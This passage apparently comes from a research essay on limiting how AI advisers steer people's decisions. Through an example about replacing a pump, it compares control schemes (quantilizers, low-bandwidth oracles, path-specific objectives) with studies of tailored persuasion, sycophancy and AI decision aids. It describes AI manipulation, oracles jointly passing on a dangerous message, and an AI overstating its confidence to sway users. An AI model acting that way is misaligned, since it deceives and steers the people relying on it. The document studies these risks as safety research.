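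A quantilizer's guarantee weakens with repetition, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With q = 1/5, a single message is at most five times as likely as in the base distribution, but a particular series of ten messages can be 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) times as likely. A series that engineers would almost never send by chance could therefore become nearly certain, even though each message in it would be unremarkable.

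The remedy is to quantilize the whole series, ranking all possible series of ten messages and drawing from the top fifth. The limit of five then applies to the series as a whole. If the adviser aims for as many replacements as possible across ten separate pumps, the average probability of replacement is about 0.61 per pump, compared with 0.9 when it quantilizes each message separately. But few advisers have all ten questions in advance. A system that ranks whole series must also look far ahead, which myopic training tries to prevent.

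Low-bandwidth oracles have a similar problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that any message of up to five bits is safe, and that users want to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes ten bits. The users could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the two oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message. Each oracle should therefore care only about the reward for its next answer, and its users should settle that reward before they ask anything else.

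### Random choice or a fixed rule

The adviser could instead follow a rule such as "state the two strongest facts", where an engineer judges strength without considering the manager. Like the draw, this rule leaves the adviser nothing to choose, as long as the facts have a clear ranking.

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied an informed party that can verifiably disclose some, but not all, of its information. They showed that limiting its discretion can make the disclosures more informative and improve decisions. For example, suppose the manager knows that either two or four of the six facts favour replacing the pump, and thinks the two cases equally likely. The seller's adviser can find two such facts in either case, so a manager who knows what the adviser wants learns nothing from hearing them. If the adviser instead draws two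 facts at random, both will favour replacing with probability 6/15 when four of the six do, and 1/15 when only two do. A manager who hears two such facts can then be 86% sure that four favour replacing.

The strongest facts may be more or less informative to the manager than random ones, depending on the evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the highest values from a large sample with the same number of values drawn at random, and proved that the distribution of the data determines which are more informative. A short University of Copenhagen account of the research, *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, gives the example of an examiner who could ask questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger set.

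Suppose two vibration readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher reading's error has a standard deviation of only 0.83, so a manager who knows it is the higher one and corrects for that can estimate the true vibration better than from a random reading. If the errors instead follow an exponential distribution, which is always positive and sometimes large, the standard deviation of the higher reading's error rises from 1 to 1.12, and a random reading is better. In both cases the manager has to know how the reading was chosen. A manager who mistakes the two strongest facts for a typical sample will overreact to them.

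A fixed rule is much easier to check than a random draw, because an auditor can rank the facts again and see from one message whether the adviser followed the rule. A random draw produces two facts for replacing a fifth of the time, so three such messages in a row would happen by chance about once in 125 tries. To check a random draw, the auditor needs either many messages or a trustworthy record of the draws. But if an engineer misjudges which facts are strong, a fixed rule will push every manager in the same direction, while chance imbalances in random draws even out across plants.

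Developers could also apply the rule first and choose at random only to break ties. Suppose the engineer ranks the vibration first but can't decide whether the failure at the other plant or the pump's last inspection comes next. An adviser free to break the tie could move the manager's estimate to 0.9 or 0.5, whichever it preferred. If separate code tossed a coin instead, the manager's estimate would be 0.7 on average, and the message would include the vibration either way.

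## How much useful tailoring does the restriction cost?

Under a fixed rule such as "state the two strongest facts", every manager gets the same message. People who explain things well usually adapt to the listener. An engineer describes a fault differently to a finance director than to a fitter, and neither feels manipulated. The loss from the restriction depends on how much of this tailoring requires predicting the listener's decision, and on how much good the tailoring does.

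### How speakers model their listeners

Someone whose watch reads 3:08 will probably say it is ten past three. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber argue that people round to help the listener, who can usually draw the same conclusions from the round number with less effort.

The Rational Speech Acts model, which Frank and Goodman published in 2012, turns this kind of consideration into mathematics. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, set it out as follows:

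1. A literal listener starts with a probability P(w) for each possible state of the world w. On hearing message u, the listener rules out every state in which u is false and rescales the rest, which gives P_L(w | u).
2. The speaker knows the true state and values each message at log P_L(w | u), so a message is worth more if it leaves the listener more confident of the truth.
3. The speaker picks each message with a probability proportional to exp(β · log P_L(w | u)), where β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best one. At β = 1 this is proportional to P_L(w | u) itself.

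Suppose a plant has a small green pump, a small red pump and a large red pump. One of them is faulty, and an engineer has time to shout one word to the manager. The table shows the probability that a literal listener assigns to each pump after hearing each word.

| Word | Small green pump | Small red pump | Large red pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Small" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "Red" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
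| "Large" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the small green pump is faulty and β = 1, the engineer says "green" with probability 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and "small" with probability 1/3. If the small red pump is faulty, "small" and "red" are equally good and the engineer says each half the time. A manager who understands this and hears "small" gives the small red pump a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, although the word fits both small pumps equally well.

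Tailoring enters through the starting probabilities P(w). Suppose the manager knows that the small green pump went to the scrapyard last week. "Small" then identifies the small red pump, while "red" still leaves two candidates. An engineer who knows what the manager knows, and always picks the best word, says "small", and the manager walks to the right pump every time. An engineer who has to ignore the manager's knowledge sees two equally good words and picks one at random, so the manager finds the right pump 75% of the time.

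A listener-blind rule therefore loses 25 points here, while an outcome-blind rule loses none. Under the outcome-blind rule, the engineer chooses a message based on what the manager will believe, without considering what the manager will do about the pump.

### When the useful message is not the accurate one

In the three-pump example, a manager who believes the right thing also goes to the right pump. Sumers and colleagues point out that most laboratory games about communication share this feature, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a speaker wants to inform or wants a particular action. They illustrate the difference with a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who only wants to reduce the friend's uncertainty has no more reason to mention an approaching car than a passing cloud. One who wants a particular action says "Cross after that car passes!", and one who wants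 the friend to choose well says "Look both ways!"

They built a game to compare these aims. A listener chooses one of three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Green adds 2, for example, and blue subtracts 2. The speaker knows the values and sends one message, which may be false, about one feature. The table gives averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects.

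| What the speaker aims at | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Listener's reward now | Listener's reward in other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The single best action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Good results, whatever the listener chooses | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

When the speaker chose messages to influence the listener's action, the reward more than doubled, but mostly through lies. If the best object on offer was a circle, the speaker might overstate what circles were worth. The listener then chose well but still held a false belief when making the next choice. When the speaker instead sought good results over all nine objects in the game at once and always sent its best message, every message was true, and the listener's average reward across the sets of three was 1.28.

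Real speakers fall between these extremes. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people pursued both accurate beliefs and good decisions, and gave up some of each when the two conflicted. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) applied similar tests to the language models of the time and found that training on human feedback had improved both honesty and helpfulness.

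An adviser limited to true messages can still gain by picking the relevant one. Suppose a listener in this game doesn't know what any feature is worth and must choose between a red circle and a blue circle. There are six true messages, one for each of three colours and three shapes. If red adds nothing, only "blue subtracts 2" helps. A speaker who picks a true message at random gets the listener to the better object 58% of the time, while one who sends the message about blue succeeds almost always.

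To find that message, the speaker only has to compare the two objects and name the feature that makes the biggest difference to their value, without forecasting what the listener will choose. An outcome-blind adviser may follow this kind of rule because it uses the listener's options and what they are worth. The pump adviser could likewise learn that the manager is choosing between repair and replacement, and drop every fact that bears equally on both.

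### Byrnes's objection

So far the speaker has had one simple thing to say, but Byrnes's objection to this kind of blindness concerns harder material. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the most important use of a very capable AI will be to work out true and important things about the world, especially about how to make AI safe, and explain them to people. In Byrnes's view, an AI that didn't care what people believed afterwards would produce "slop" or be incomprehensible.

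Byrnes wants something more like a "disagreeable nerd". Such an AI would want people to understand, notice where they are confused, and plan how to set them straight by explaining better. The argument against outcome-blindness then runs as follows:

1. Explaining something new and unintuitive takes planning aimed at the listener's state of mind.
2. That planning is a form of optimisation, and its target is the listener's beliefs.
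3. Beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that optimises what people believe is also optimising, to some degree, what they want.
4. An AI that is forbidden to optimise what people end up wanting therefore can't explain anything difficult well.

The first step is hard to dispute, since a teacher who recites a proof without checking whether the class is following will leave most students confused. The second step already rules out listener-blind selection for difficult subjects. It also shows why LCDT removes too much, because it leaves an adviser indifferent between a helpful message and gibberish.

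Only the third step threatens outcome-blind selection. A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, without aiming for a particular conclusion. If some people understood an argument that something was dangerous but dismissed it because of a prior bias, the AI would not try to work around the bias.

### Can an adviser aim at understanding alone?

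Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that the pump will fail this year, and the manager will replace it if the chance seems higher than 25%. A manager who starts at 10% and comes to understand the evidence will switch from waiting to replacing, so the belief and the decision change together, as Byrnes says. But an adviser that aims at an accurate belief does not favor either decision. If the evidence had supported 10% and the manager had started at 30%, the same adviser would have moved the manager from replacing to waiting. The decision depends on the evidence about the pump and the manager's own threshold.

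The reply is weaker when the adviser has limited time and must choose which of several accurate beliefs to teach. The adviser could spend ten minutes on the vibration readings or on the cheaper model that comes out next year. Both lessons are accurate, but they push the manager in opposite directions. The rule "aim at understanding" doesn't determine which one to give, so an adviser that prefers new pumps can act on that preference by teaching about vibration. An engineer's ranking or a coin toss could settle the topic before the adviser plans the explanation.

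The test of understanding matters too, because an adviser scored on whether the manager agrees that the pump is in danger has a reason to exaggerate. It has much less reason if it is scored on whether the manager can say what the readings show and what would count against that interpretation. One objection in the same discussion is that a conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand something well, and can't tell from the inside that it is false. Scoring agreement rewards the conspiracy theorist as much as the good teacher, but testing people on the evidence at least exposes the gaps.

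Another commenter accepted some loss of quality. Under this proposal, an AI may try to influence people's beliefs on the questions they asked about, without considering what those beliefs will lead to. If it thinks the obvious reading of a document would have bad results, it leaves an open note explaining the worry instead of reframing the discussion to prevent them. The pump adviser would explain the vibration as well as it can when the manager asks about it, and say plainly that next year's price also matters, without arranging the conversation to favor either decision.

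For some subjects, though, understanding and caring are almost the same. A person who fully takes in an account of how pigs suffer on farms will often want to eat less pork. An adviser can stay neutral about whether people care about such a subject only by aiming to give them a shallower understanding of it. Byrnes's objection is strongest for these subjects and weakest for questions such as whether a pump will fail.

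### Cutting the path that runs through the decision

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a mathematical version of this split. It divides the world into ordinary parts and *delicate* ones. A part, such as a person's political beliefs, is delicate if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. The system then learns to maximise only the effect that its actions have on the reward through routes that avoid the delicate parts.

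In practice, the designers replace the delicate part Z with the value it would have taken if the system had followed some default action. For action a and default action ā, the system maximises

U(a, Z under ā) instead of U(a, Z under a)

Z under ā doesn't depend on a, so the system gains nothing by changing Z. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no control incentive over the delicate part, in the sense the MONA paper later used.

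In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent notices and takes the short path. It can therefore respond to changes in the delicate part without trying to cause them.

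For the pump adviser, the manager's decision would be delicate, but their understanding would not. Suppose the adviser's score is the manager's understanding, between 0 and 1, plus the probability p(m) of replacement. Two facts in favor of replacing the pump rest on vibration readings that this manager would only half follow, while a pair with one fact on each side is easy to understand.

| Message | Understanding | p(m) | Ordinary score | Path-specific score (default p = 0.5) |
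|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts for replacing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| One fact for each side | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The ordinary adviser sends the one-sided message, while the path-specific adviser sends the clear one because its preference for a new pump adds the same 0.5 to both scores. The path-specific adviser can still choose plain words for a manager from the finance department. An LCDT adviser would have no incentive to do so if its model treated the manager as a single agent.

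The method accepts Byrnes's entanglement as a fact and removes the incentive to exploit it. The manager's understanding still affects the manager's decision, but the adviser's score ignores that link. The designers must, however, be able to model what the manager believes about pigs separately from how much the manager cares about them. If one variable stands for both, marking it as delicate removes the reward for explaining, and leaving it unmarked brings back the reward for steering.

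Farquhar and colleagues add that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Proving stability is an open problem. In their example of an unstable case, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

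The test of the method used the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, with users' interests as the delicate part. Three versions of the default all reduced the drift in interests without meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their interests.

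The researchers also chose not to mark users' loyalty as delicate, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn it through good service. Loyalty therefore changed as much as before. An adviser would still have an incentive to build reliance if its designers made the same choice.

The default is also hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, designers can't determine from experiments alone how much of an effect ran through the delicate part, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. For a single message to a manager, they could use the average decision across the 15 admissible messages, but for a year of conversations they would need a model of how the manager's views would have developed with a different adviser.

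### Penalising every change in a person's values

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a blunter rule in 2024. Harms couldn't find a formal line between good counsel and manipulation, and so suggested as a stopgap that an AI should avoid both. The AI compares the values its principal (the person it serves) would hold under its plan with the values that person would hold if it did nothing. Harms's formula for a good plan is

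empowerment × similarity

where empowerment is how much the plan increases the person's power to get what they value, and similarity runs from 1, if the two sets of values are identical, to 0, if they don't overlap.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the manager puts safety before cost without the adviser, and a 70% chance after a conversation about accidents at other plants. If similarity means the overlap between the two distributions, it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the conversation loses a fifth of its score. It scores higher than a plan that doesn't change the manager's values only if it adds over 25% more to the manager's power than that plan does.

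Harms concedes that this discourages even harmless conversations, such as one about the history of philosophy. Byrnes at first thought the concession understated the problem, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the rule protects only a person's basic values, so an AI may still change their plans, for example by saying that a store is closed. It should not tell intense stories about pigs suffering that change how much the person cares about pigs. Byrnes then agreed that the criticism might have been overstated, but still saw no way to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI Byrnes studies.

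The stopgap also makes it harder for an AI to protect people from manipulation by others. If an advertiser would have changed the manager's values while the AI did nothing, blocking the advertiser counts as a departure from the baseline. Harms suggests shortening the comparison to the present moment, so the baseline is roughly what the manager values now. Harms later dropped the whole formula because its measure of power contained a subtraction that could reward an AI for making the world terrible by most people's standards.

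The penalty on changed values would have almost no effect on advice about a pump. All 15 messages change the manager's plan and none changes what the manager cares about, so the adviser could send two facts that favor replacing the pump every time without losing any similarity. Outcome-blind selection would stop the adviser from choosing facts to get the pump replaced, but it would still allow the story about the pigs, which could change what a listener cares about, if the story were true and relevant and the adviser didn't choose it for its effect. An adviser could follow both rules, but that would rule out some conversations that people would have been glad to have.

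### What tailoring achieves in practice

Health researchers have tailored messages to individuals for decades. Typically, a computer program uses a person's questionnaire answers to assemble a letter about their own smoking or diet. *Does Tailoring Matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of such printed material, with 58,454 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.074 between receiving it and changing behaviour. If half of all participants changed, this would mean about 54 in 100 with tailored material and 46 in 100 without. Some comparison groups received no material at all, so part of this small effect comes from getting any message.

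Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010) pooled 88 computer-tailored programmes on smoking, diet, exercise and breast screening and found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th to about the 57th percentile.

The best evidence on tailored advice from a chatbot is a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most of them talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. In half of these conversations, the model could see the person's demographic details, survey answers and replies to questions about the problem. The researchers also varied how safety-minded and how practical the model's instructions were. A control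 group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, participants reported whether they had followed any advice and how they felt.

| | Without personal information | With personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 73.6% | 77.7% |
| Rating gain linked to following the advice (5-point scale) | 0.90 | 1.09 |

The personal information led about one more person in 24 to follow the advice. The model didn't give more advice when it had this information, so the researchers think people probably followed it more because it fitted their situations better. Well-being at follow-up was also slightly higher with personal information, by 0.05 on a combined score, but this group did no better than people who had talked about their hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby.

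These results put only a loose limit on how much an adviser loses by being blind. The model without personal information was not listener-blind, because it had 20 minutes to learn about the person by talking to them. The 4.1-point difference measures what a file of personal information adds to a conversation, and the loss could be much larger under a rule that also forbade the model to adapt within the conversation. An outcome-blind adviser could use the file, for instance to avoid recommending a gym to someone who can't afford one. It would lose only the part of the 4.1 points that came from predicting what would persuade the person, which the trial doesn't measure separately.

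Whether people follow advice is also a poor measure of its quality. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, participants reported following more than 60% of the advice that graders rated as high-stakes, about the same as for trivial advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. The study relied on self-reports and covered only one conversation per person, whereas a chatbot with months of memory could tailor its advice much more closely.

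### Gains in persuasion are not gains in understanding

Experiments on political and social issues measure how much tailoring helps the persuader. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent was given personal details about the participant, such as age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

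Larger experiments found much less benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave 8,587 people political messages from GPT-4, some written for the individual reader. The targeted messages shifted opinions by 4.8 percentage points and the untargeted ones by 6.2, a difference that chance could explain.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation added less than either. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

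An adviser that gives up this kind of tailoring loses influence, which is the intended effect. None of these experiments shows a loss to the listener, since a participant who agrees more with a randomly assigned position is no better informed. The health studies are harder to classify. Most smokers who quit after a tailored letter are glad they did, but an outcome-blind program could not have chosen its sentences by how well they get people to quit.

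An experiment could settle how much useful tailoring the restriction prevents by giving everyone the same facts, tailoring only the wording and background explanation, and testing what people understood separately from what they chose. Until someone runs it, we can only estimate the loss from what each rule forbids.

| The adviser fits its message to | Pump example | Listener-blind rule | Outcome-blind rule |
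|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the options | Leaving out facts that bear equally on repair and replacement | Allowed | Allowed |
| What the listener already knows | Leaving out an inspection that the manager carried out | Forbidden | Allowed |
| What the listener can follow | "Shakes twice as hard" instead of millimetres per second | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The listener's mood | Holding back a warning that the manager would find preachy | Forbidden | Borderline |
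| The listener's likely decision | Adding the one fact that would tip the manager | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The second and third rows contain most of what people value in a good explanation, so a listener-blind adviser loses much of the useful tailoring, while an outcome-blind one loses little. The outcome-blind adviser's loss is in the last row, because the one fact that sways the manager is sometimes the one that prevents a mistake.

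### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Developers can also make a model blind to one specific thing about the listener. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They recorded the model's answer to a plain question, then added a cue that should make no difference, such as the user's opinion about the answer. They trained the model to respond to the altered question as it had to the plain one. In a variant, they trained the model's internal activity to match instead of its words.

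Both versions reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's tendency to adopt users' mistaken beliefs by about the same amount. Safety training on old example answers can make a model less capable or teach it outdated rules. The method avoids this common side effect because the model learns from its own current answers.

This is an encouraging result, and it suggests that blindness sacrifices little useful tailoring, but the user's opinion was irrelevant by design. When people ask for advice, their opinions often matter. A manager who says "I think this much vibration is normal for an old pump" has revealed a misunderstanding that a good adviser would address. A model that had learned to answer as if the manager had said nothing would not correct it. Developers could instead train a model to give the same verdict and choose the same facts whatever the user believes, but let the explanation address what the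 user got wrong.

Consistency training also removes only the steering that varies with the user's opinion. A manager who leans towards a new pump and one who leans towards waiting then both get the message the adviser would have sent to a manager with no opinion. If that message was balanced, training removes the flattery and little else. But if it contained two facts that support replacing the pump, the adviser now steers both managers towards a new one.

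## How much worse, or better, are the decisions that follow?

In the pump example, an adviser that acts in the plant's interest and is allowed to use its forecasts leads the manager to the right choice 90% of the time. An outcome-blind rule loses some of that accuracy. The loss depends on how well advisers actually use such forecasts and how often they would use them against the listener's interests.

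### Human advisers who overlook the listener's wariness

People who give advice often fail to predict how the listener will take it. In *Paternalistic Persuasion*, Ballyk (2024) studied advisers who want the listener to do well but whom the listener does not fully trust. Ballyk later revised the paper as *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (2025).

The 136 participants, students at the University of Toronto, played a game about watering a plant. One of three pots in a row contains a seed, and each pot has a sprinkler above it. The listener earns $16 if the sprinkler above the seed runs, $13 if the one next to it runs, and $10 if the one two pots away runs. Sprinkler 1 runs unless the listener accepts a recommendation to switch. The listener knows only the odds that each pot contains the seed, which are 9 in 20 for pot 1, 7 in 20 for pot 2 and 4 in 20 for pot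 3. The adviser knows where the seed is and earns the same as the listener. Only a third of the recommendations come from the adviser, and the rest come from a computer that always recommends sprinkler 3.

A listener has good reason to be wary of a recommendation for sprinkler 3. If advisers always name the right sprinkler, ten out of eleven such recommendations come from the computer, and accepting one earns $12.59 on average, while refusing it earns $13.41. In a typical round, 70% of listeners would accept a switch to sprinkler 2 and refuse a switch to sprinkler 3. An adviser who knows that the seed is in pot 3 therefore does best by recommending sprinkler 2, because the listener will probably accept and earn $13 instead of refusing and earning $10.

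Only 21% of advisers followed the best strategy in the first round. Another 63% named the right sprinkler every time, which would have been best if listeners accepted every recommendation. Advisers learned after each round how their listener would have responded, but by the twentieth round only 45% were following the best strategy.

Ballyk then reversed the order of play, so that listeners committed first and advisers chose a recommendation for each possible type of listener. Against wary listeners, 78% of advisers now chose the best strategy. This makes it unlikely that the earlier advisers disliked lying or could not work out the best reply. Apparently they had not thought about how listeners would respond at all. In a second experiment with 130 other participants, Ballyk asked them before every sixth round to predict what most people in the other role would do. This corrected much of the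 mistake but not all of it, raising the share of advisers who followed the best strategy to 32% in the first round and 68% in the twentieth.

The prompt asked advisers for a forecast, which an outcome-blind rule tells them to ignore. Ignoring it was not very expensive in this game. When the seed was in pot 3, naming the right sprinkler cost the pair an average of $1.41 each compared with recommending sprinkler 2. The seed is there one time in five, so the average cost was about 28 cents each per recommendation.

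The "best" recommendation also hides the adviser's real opinion. Ballyk gives the example of Canadian guidance to have at most two alcoholic drinks a week, although the average adult drinks nearly five times that. A doctor could recommend something in between. A patient who cuts down to five drinks is probably healthier than one who ignores the advice to have two, but does not learn what the doctor believes. In conversation, the doctor could say that two is best and that five would already help. Ballyk's advisers could send only a bare recommendation, so blindness probably does less harm in conversation than in the game.

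The better recommendation also depends on how much listeners trust the adviser. When the seed is in pot 3, recommending sprinkler 2 earns listeners an average of 10 + 3s dollars, where s is the share who accept that switch. Recommending sprinkler 3 earns them 10 + 6t, where t is the share who accept that one. The honest recommendation, sprinkler 3, earns more whenever t is more than half of s. If a blind rule that outsiders could check made listeners less wary, the blind adviser could earn them $16 where the strategic one earns them $13. Nobody has tested whether it would.

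### Decision aids that predict the user's reaction

An AI system can learn from thousands of past decisions to predict people's reactions, and use those predictions every time it gives advice. Several experiments have measured whether people then decide correctly, which the GPT-4o advice trial could not do because personal problems have no known correct answers to check against.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, changed how confident an AI appeared. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which period a painting came from, by moving a pointer on a scale. They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move the pointer again. They did so only about half the time. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict whether a person would move and how far. They used the forecasts to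 find the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. The displayed confidence was

1 / (1 + e^−(α · A + β))

where A is the log-odds of the AI's true confidence in its preferred answer. With α = 1 and β = 0, people see the true confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, a true confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and no answer ever appears with less than 73%.

The fitted formula, which exaggerated the AI's advice, raised new UK participants' final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points overall, with gains of 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on recognising American cities. The AI was right almost 90% of the time on these questions, so moving people towards its answer usually helped. In the researchers' simulations, the gain was 3.1 points when the AI was right 85% of the time and 0.7 when it was right 75% of the time.

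An outcome-blind adviser would have missed the whole gain, but so would any adviser limited to true messages, since the AI claimed to be surer than it was. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They also did not study how people adapt, and a user who discovers that "80%" means 60% will probably start to discount it.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let a program choose what kind of help to give. Participants picked the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. For each question, the program could show nothing, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation. It learned from the answers of 142 people which kind of help led to correct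 decisions, taking into account what each person knew about the subject and how much they liked to think hard.

In two tests, with 316 and 964 people, participants who received this help were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the first test, participants who liked to think hard got 75% of the questions right, compared with 59% for similar people without help and 71% for the AI's own recommendations.

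Much of the gain came from the program usually withholding its recommendation when it was wrong. An outcome-blind adviser could do this too, because a rule to keep quiet when unsure depends on the adviser's reliability and not on the listener's decision. It would have lost only the ability to fit the help to the person. When the program aimed at accuracy, the help it chose for people who liked to think hard did not differ significantly from the help it chose for others. The result is optimistic, though, because the researchers told the program whether each recommendation was correct, which a real adviser can only estimate.

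*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, tested explanations aimed at a predicted mistake. The AI explained why its choice was better than the one a typical person would make, instead of listing every reason. Among 628 participants, this improved the decisions people later made without the AI more than ordinary explanations did, and accuracy with the AI's help was no lower.

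The forecast here is of what people would choose before hearing any advice, which makes it a borderline case under an outcome-blind rule. In another version, participants gave their own answer first and the AI explained the difference. Accuracy and learning did not differ significantly between the two versions, so an adviser that asked people for their answer instead of predicting it would have lost little that the experiment could detect. But participants who answered first felt less competent and less in control.

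The largest loss appears in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), in which lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, both with help from a simulated AI. Participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

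The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its recommendation when the rating was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when the rating was above 8. Accuracy rose by 10% to 19% at low trust and by 8% to 20% at high trust. These figures cover only problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so the gain over all problems is smaller.

An outcome-blind adviser would have missed this gain, because the trust rating is useful here only as a forecast of whether the person will accept the recommendation. It could show everybody the same explanations, but Srinivasan and Thomason found that this worked less well. Always giving reasons in favour of the recommendation made the doctors less accurate. When the AI was overconfident about science questions, always giving reasons against its answer left highly trusting people worse off than giving no explanation. The study had only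 20 doctors in each condition, and its method needs users to keep reporting their trust, because the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour.

In 2026, *Should I stay or should I show?* compared a learned policy that decides when to show people an AI's answer with a simple outcome-blind alternative, letting people ask for it. The 545 participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones or identified objects in noisy pictures, with a limit on how often they could see the AI's answer. On pictures, people were right 80% of the time when the policy decided and 77% when they decided for themselves. On emails, they were right 82% and 83% of the time. So an adviser that waits for a request would have lost three points of accuracy on pictures and almost nothing on emails. On emails, people also followed the AI's answer 85% of the time when it arrived unasked, compared with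 96% when they had asked for it.

Fixed rules did nearly as well as the learned policy on recorded decisions. Showing the AI's answer for every email lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%, while showing it for every picture raised accuracy from 77% to 85%. The learned policy reached at best 81% for emails and 86% for pictures, so never showing the answer for emails and always showing it for pictures would have come within two points. But developers would need trials with real decisions to discover which fixed rule suits which task, so they would have used outcomes to choose the rule even though the adviser doesn't use them to choose a message.

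### Genetic counselling and the rule against steering

Genetic counsellors tried for decades to follow a norm much like outcome-blindness, called *non-directiveness*. It requires a counsellor to explain the chance that a child will inherit a condition, and the available tests and options, without recommending a decision. The profession adopted the norm partly to distance itself from eugenics. Counsellors may still adapt an explanation to what the client understands, so the norm is closer to outcome-blind than listener-blind.

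In practice, counsellors did not keep to the norm of being non-directive, even though they had learned it and broadly supported it. In 1997, Susan Michie and colleagues reported that transcripts of 131 consultations contained an average of almost six pieces of advice each, and about as many statements evaluating the client's situation or options. Neither the counsellors, the clients, nor the researchers, using their own scale, rated the consultations as uniformly non-directive. A language model with a similar instruction in its prompt could easily do no better, which is a reason to put the rule in separate code or in the training signal.

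Critics also doubted that the norm was achievable in principle. Angus Clarke, a British clinical geneticist, argued in 1991 that offering a prenatal test implies that accepting it is sensible, and that accepting it implies a willingness to act on the result. On this view, the clinic steers patients by offering the test, however neutral the conversation is. The pump adviser has the same problem, because the list of facts can steer the decision too.

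Others complained that non-directiveness let counsellors avoid difficult conversations and left frightened people without the guidance they had asked for. It also works better for decisions that depend heavily on personal values, such as whether to have a child who may inherit a serious condition, than for those that depend mostly on medical evidence. A counsellor who stayed neutral about whether someone with a high inherited risk of bowel cancer should have regular examinations would be failing that client. On this reasoning, an outcome-blind adviser does the most harm when the evidence clearly favours one option and the listener is about to choose the other.

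### A doctor may not hide a risk to prevent a refusal

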